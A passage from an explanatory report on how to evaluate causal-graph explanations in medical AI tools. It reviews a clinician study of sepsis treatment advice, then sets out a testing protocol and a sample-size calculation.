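*CausalXRL* (2026) is closer to causal discovery because its graph was learned from data, but the data were recordings of a video game. Participants were randomly assigned to see either SHAP scores or small causal models of a computer player's decisions, and they predicted how the player would behave. Only the SHAP group could also step back through earlier moments of the game, so any difference between the groups might be due to that feature instead of the causal models.

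### Intensive care clinicians and a treatment model

Clinicians have taken part in a controlled study of treatment advice learned from records, though the model had no causal graph. For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician, a well-known model for treating sepsis, on the records of 18,143 intensive care patients. The model sorts patients into 750 states by their test results and vital signs, then estimates which of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and blood pressure drugs gives patients in each state the best chance of survival. No trial had tested whether following its advice saves lives.

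Twenty-four intensive care clinicians from one US hospital system each decided how to treat four real patients while thinking aloud. They received no advice for one patient and a sentence of advice from the model for another. For another, they also saw a chart of the five readings that contributed most to placing the patient in a particular state. For the last, they saw the model's scores for five possible treatments and how often doctors had used each.

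Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale (95% range 0.24 to 1.43) when it came with the chart of readings than when it came as a sentence alone. The chart of readings also raised their confidence in their own decisions more than the sentence alone did, but neither chart seemed to change how often they followed the advice. Many clinicians accepted some parts of a recommendation and rejected or postponed others, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating.

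Nobody knows whether the extra confidence was justified, because these cases have no known correct treatment. For one patient, a 63-year-old woman, the model recommended more fluid and no change in the drug that raises blood pressure. Most of the senior doctors who saw her case without advice chose the same, but the doctor who had treated her did not change the fluid and increased the drug.

The charts also left out information a clinician would need to check the advice. The five readings explain why the software grouped this patient with certain others, but they don't show whether doctors had given more of the drug to patients who looked sicker in ways nobody recorded. All participants saw the four versions in the same order, from least to most information, so practice with the system may account for some of the higher ratings.

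No controlled study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested whether clinicians or patients judge causes better with a causal graph learned from health records. The studies in which the correct answers were known tested members of the public, students or other volunteers, while the study with clinicians had no known correct answers to compare their judgments with.

### A protocol

A hospital or vendor could run the following test to fill that gap for one product. The test uses the diabetes tool as its example.

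1. **Write questions with known answers.** Simulated records are the simplest source, because the builder sets the true effects. The table about the gene suggests a useful pair of questions: the same treatment with the same benefit, given evenly in one dataset and mainly to high-risk patients in the other. A reader who understands confounding gives the same answer to both. A completed randomised trial is a more realistic source. The builder leaves out some of its patients so that, say, wealthier people are more common among those on the newer drug, and the full trial still supplies the right answer.
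2. **Include graphs that are wrong.** In a third of the questions, delete a confounder or reverse an arrow, and ask people whether they would rely on the result. If every graph in the test is correct, a person who trusts everything gets full marks.
3. **Try the questions on a few people.** Replace any that nearly everyone gets right, which was the trouble with Deng and colleagues' six. Wang and colleagues ran a pilot of this kind to calibrate the charts for their study of how people's beliefs affect what they see in scatter plots.
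4. **Measure what people know and believe beforehand.** Ask each person, before they see any data, for the odds that the newer drug prevents strokes. Someone who starts at 9 to 1 and sees evidence worth 1.85 to 1 should end at about 17 to 1, while someone with no opinion should end at 1.85 to 1. Without the earlier figure, a researcher would mark one of them wrong. Do this at least a week before the test, since a quiz immediately beforehand changed how well people used a diagram in Kleinberg and Marsh's experiments.
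5. **Assign people at random to three groups.** One gets only the question and a description of the patients. The next gets a text table of the results, split by the main confounders. The last gets the causal graph with the same numbers. Comparing the graph with nothing shows whether the information helped, and comparing it with the table shows whether the drawing did.
6. **Record accuracy, confidence and time for every question.** Report confidence separately for right and wrong answers, because a display that makes people surer of both is dangerous. Time matters because people took nearly four minutes over a causal question with the three-group counterfactual chart, and few doctors have that long.
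7. **Publish the main comparison and the rule for excluding people before starting.** Kale and colleagues did publish their exclusion rule and then had to relax it, which readers could see and judge. Deng and colleagues' two analyses show why the main one has to be fixed in advance.

If the graph does no better than the table, the builder should give users the table.

### How many people it takes

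Suppose that 70% of answers are right with the text table and the builder hopes for 80% with the graph. Chance alone produces gaps between groups, so the groups have to be large enough for a real ten-point gain to stand out. By the usual standards, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detect a real gain 80% of the time. The figures 1.96 and 0.842 in this formula express those two standards:

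people per group = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.75 × 0.25) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)²

The 0.75 is the average of the two success rates. The expression in square brackets equals 1.712, its square is 2.93, and dividing by 0.01 gives 293.2. So each group needs 294 people who answer one question each, or 882 people for three groups.

A study needs many more participants to detect a small gain than a large one. Detecting a rise from 70% to 75% takes 1,251 people per group, while detecting a rise from 70% to 90% takes 62. A learned graph will probably produce a smaller gain than the roughly 16 points Kleinberg's team got from diagrams showing only the path to the marked answer.

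Most evaluations of the systems described so far are much smaller:

| Evaluation | Participants |
|---|---|
| Side-by-side disease graphs (Fan and colleagues) | 3 experts |
| *Outcome-Explorer*, expert sessions | 3 experts |
| Ranking of hospital changes in San Francisco | 4 clinicians |
| Causalvis | 11 specialists |
| *Outcome-Explorer*, comparison with SHAP | 18 lay users |
| Graph panel (Yen and colleagues) | 24 volunteers |
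| Sepsis advice (Sivaraman and colleagues) | 24 clinicians |
| The protocol above, with one question each | 882 |

Builders should ask experts to review a display, since even three can find a confusing button or an absurd arrow, but this review can't show that the display improves judgement. A small study may not settle the question either. With 12 people in each of two groups, each answering one question, it would have less than a 10% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 70% to 80%. A result of "no significant difference" would therefore be very weak evidence that the display doesn't help.

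Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion, because someone who gets one question right is more likely to get the others right. If the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, eight questions give as much information as about 3.3 independent ones, and the study needs 89 people per group instead of 294, or 267 clinicians in all. Sivaraman and colleagues paid participants $50 for sessions of 20 to 50 minutes. At that rate, the fees would be $13,350.

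Letting each clinician use all three displays would further reduce the number of clinicians needed, but a doctor who has seen ability to pay drawn as a confounder will look for it in every later question. Yen and colleagues kept their groups separate for that reason. A vendor that can't recruit 267 doctors could run the full test with members of the public and a smaller one with doctors, as long as it reports the range of uncertainty around the smaller test's result.
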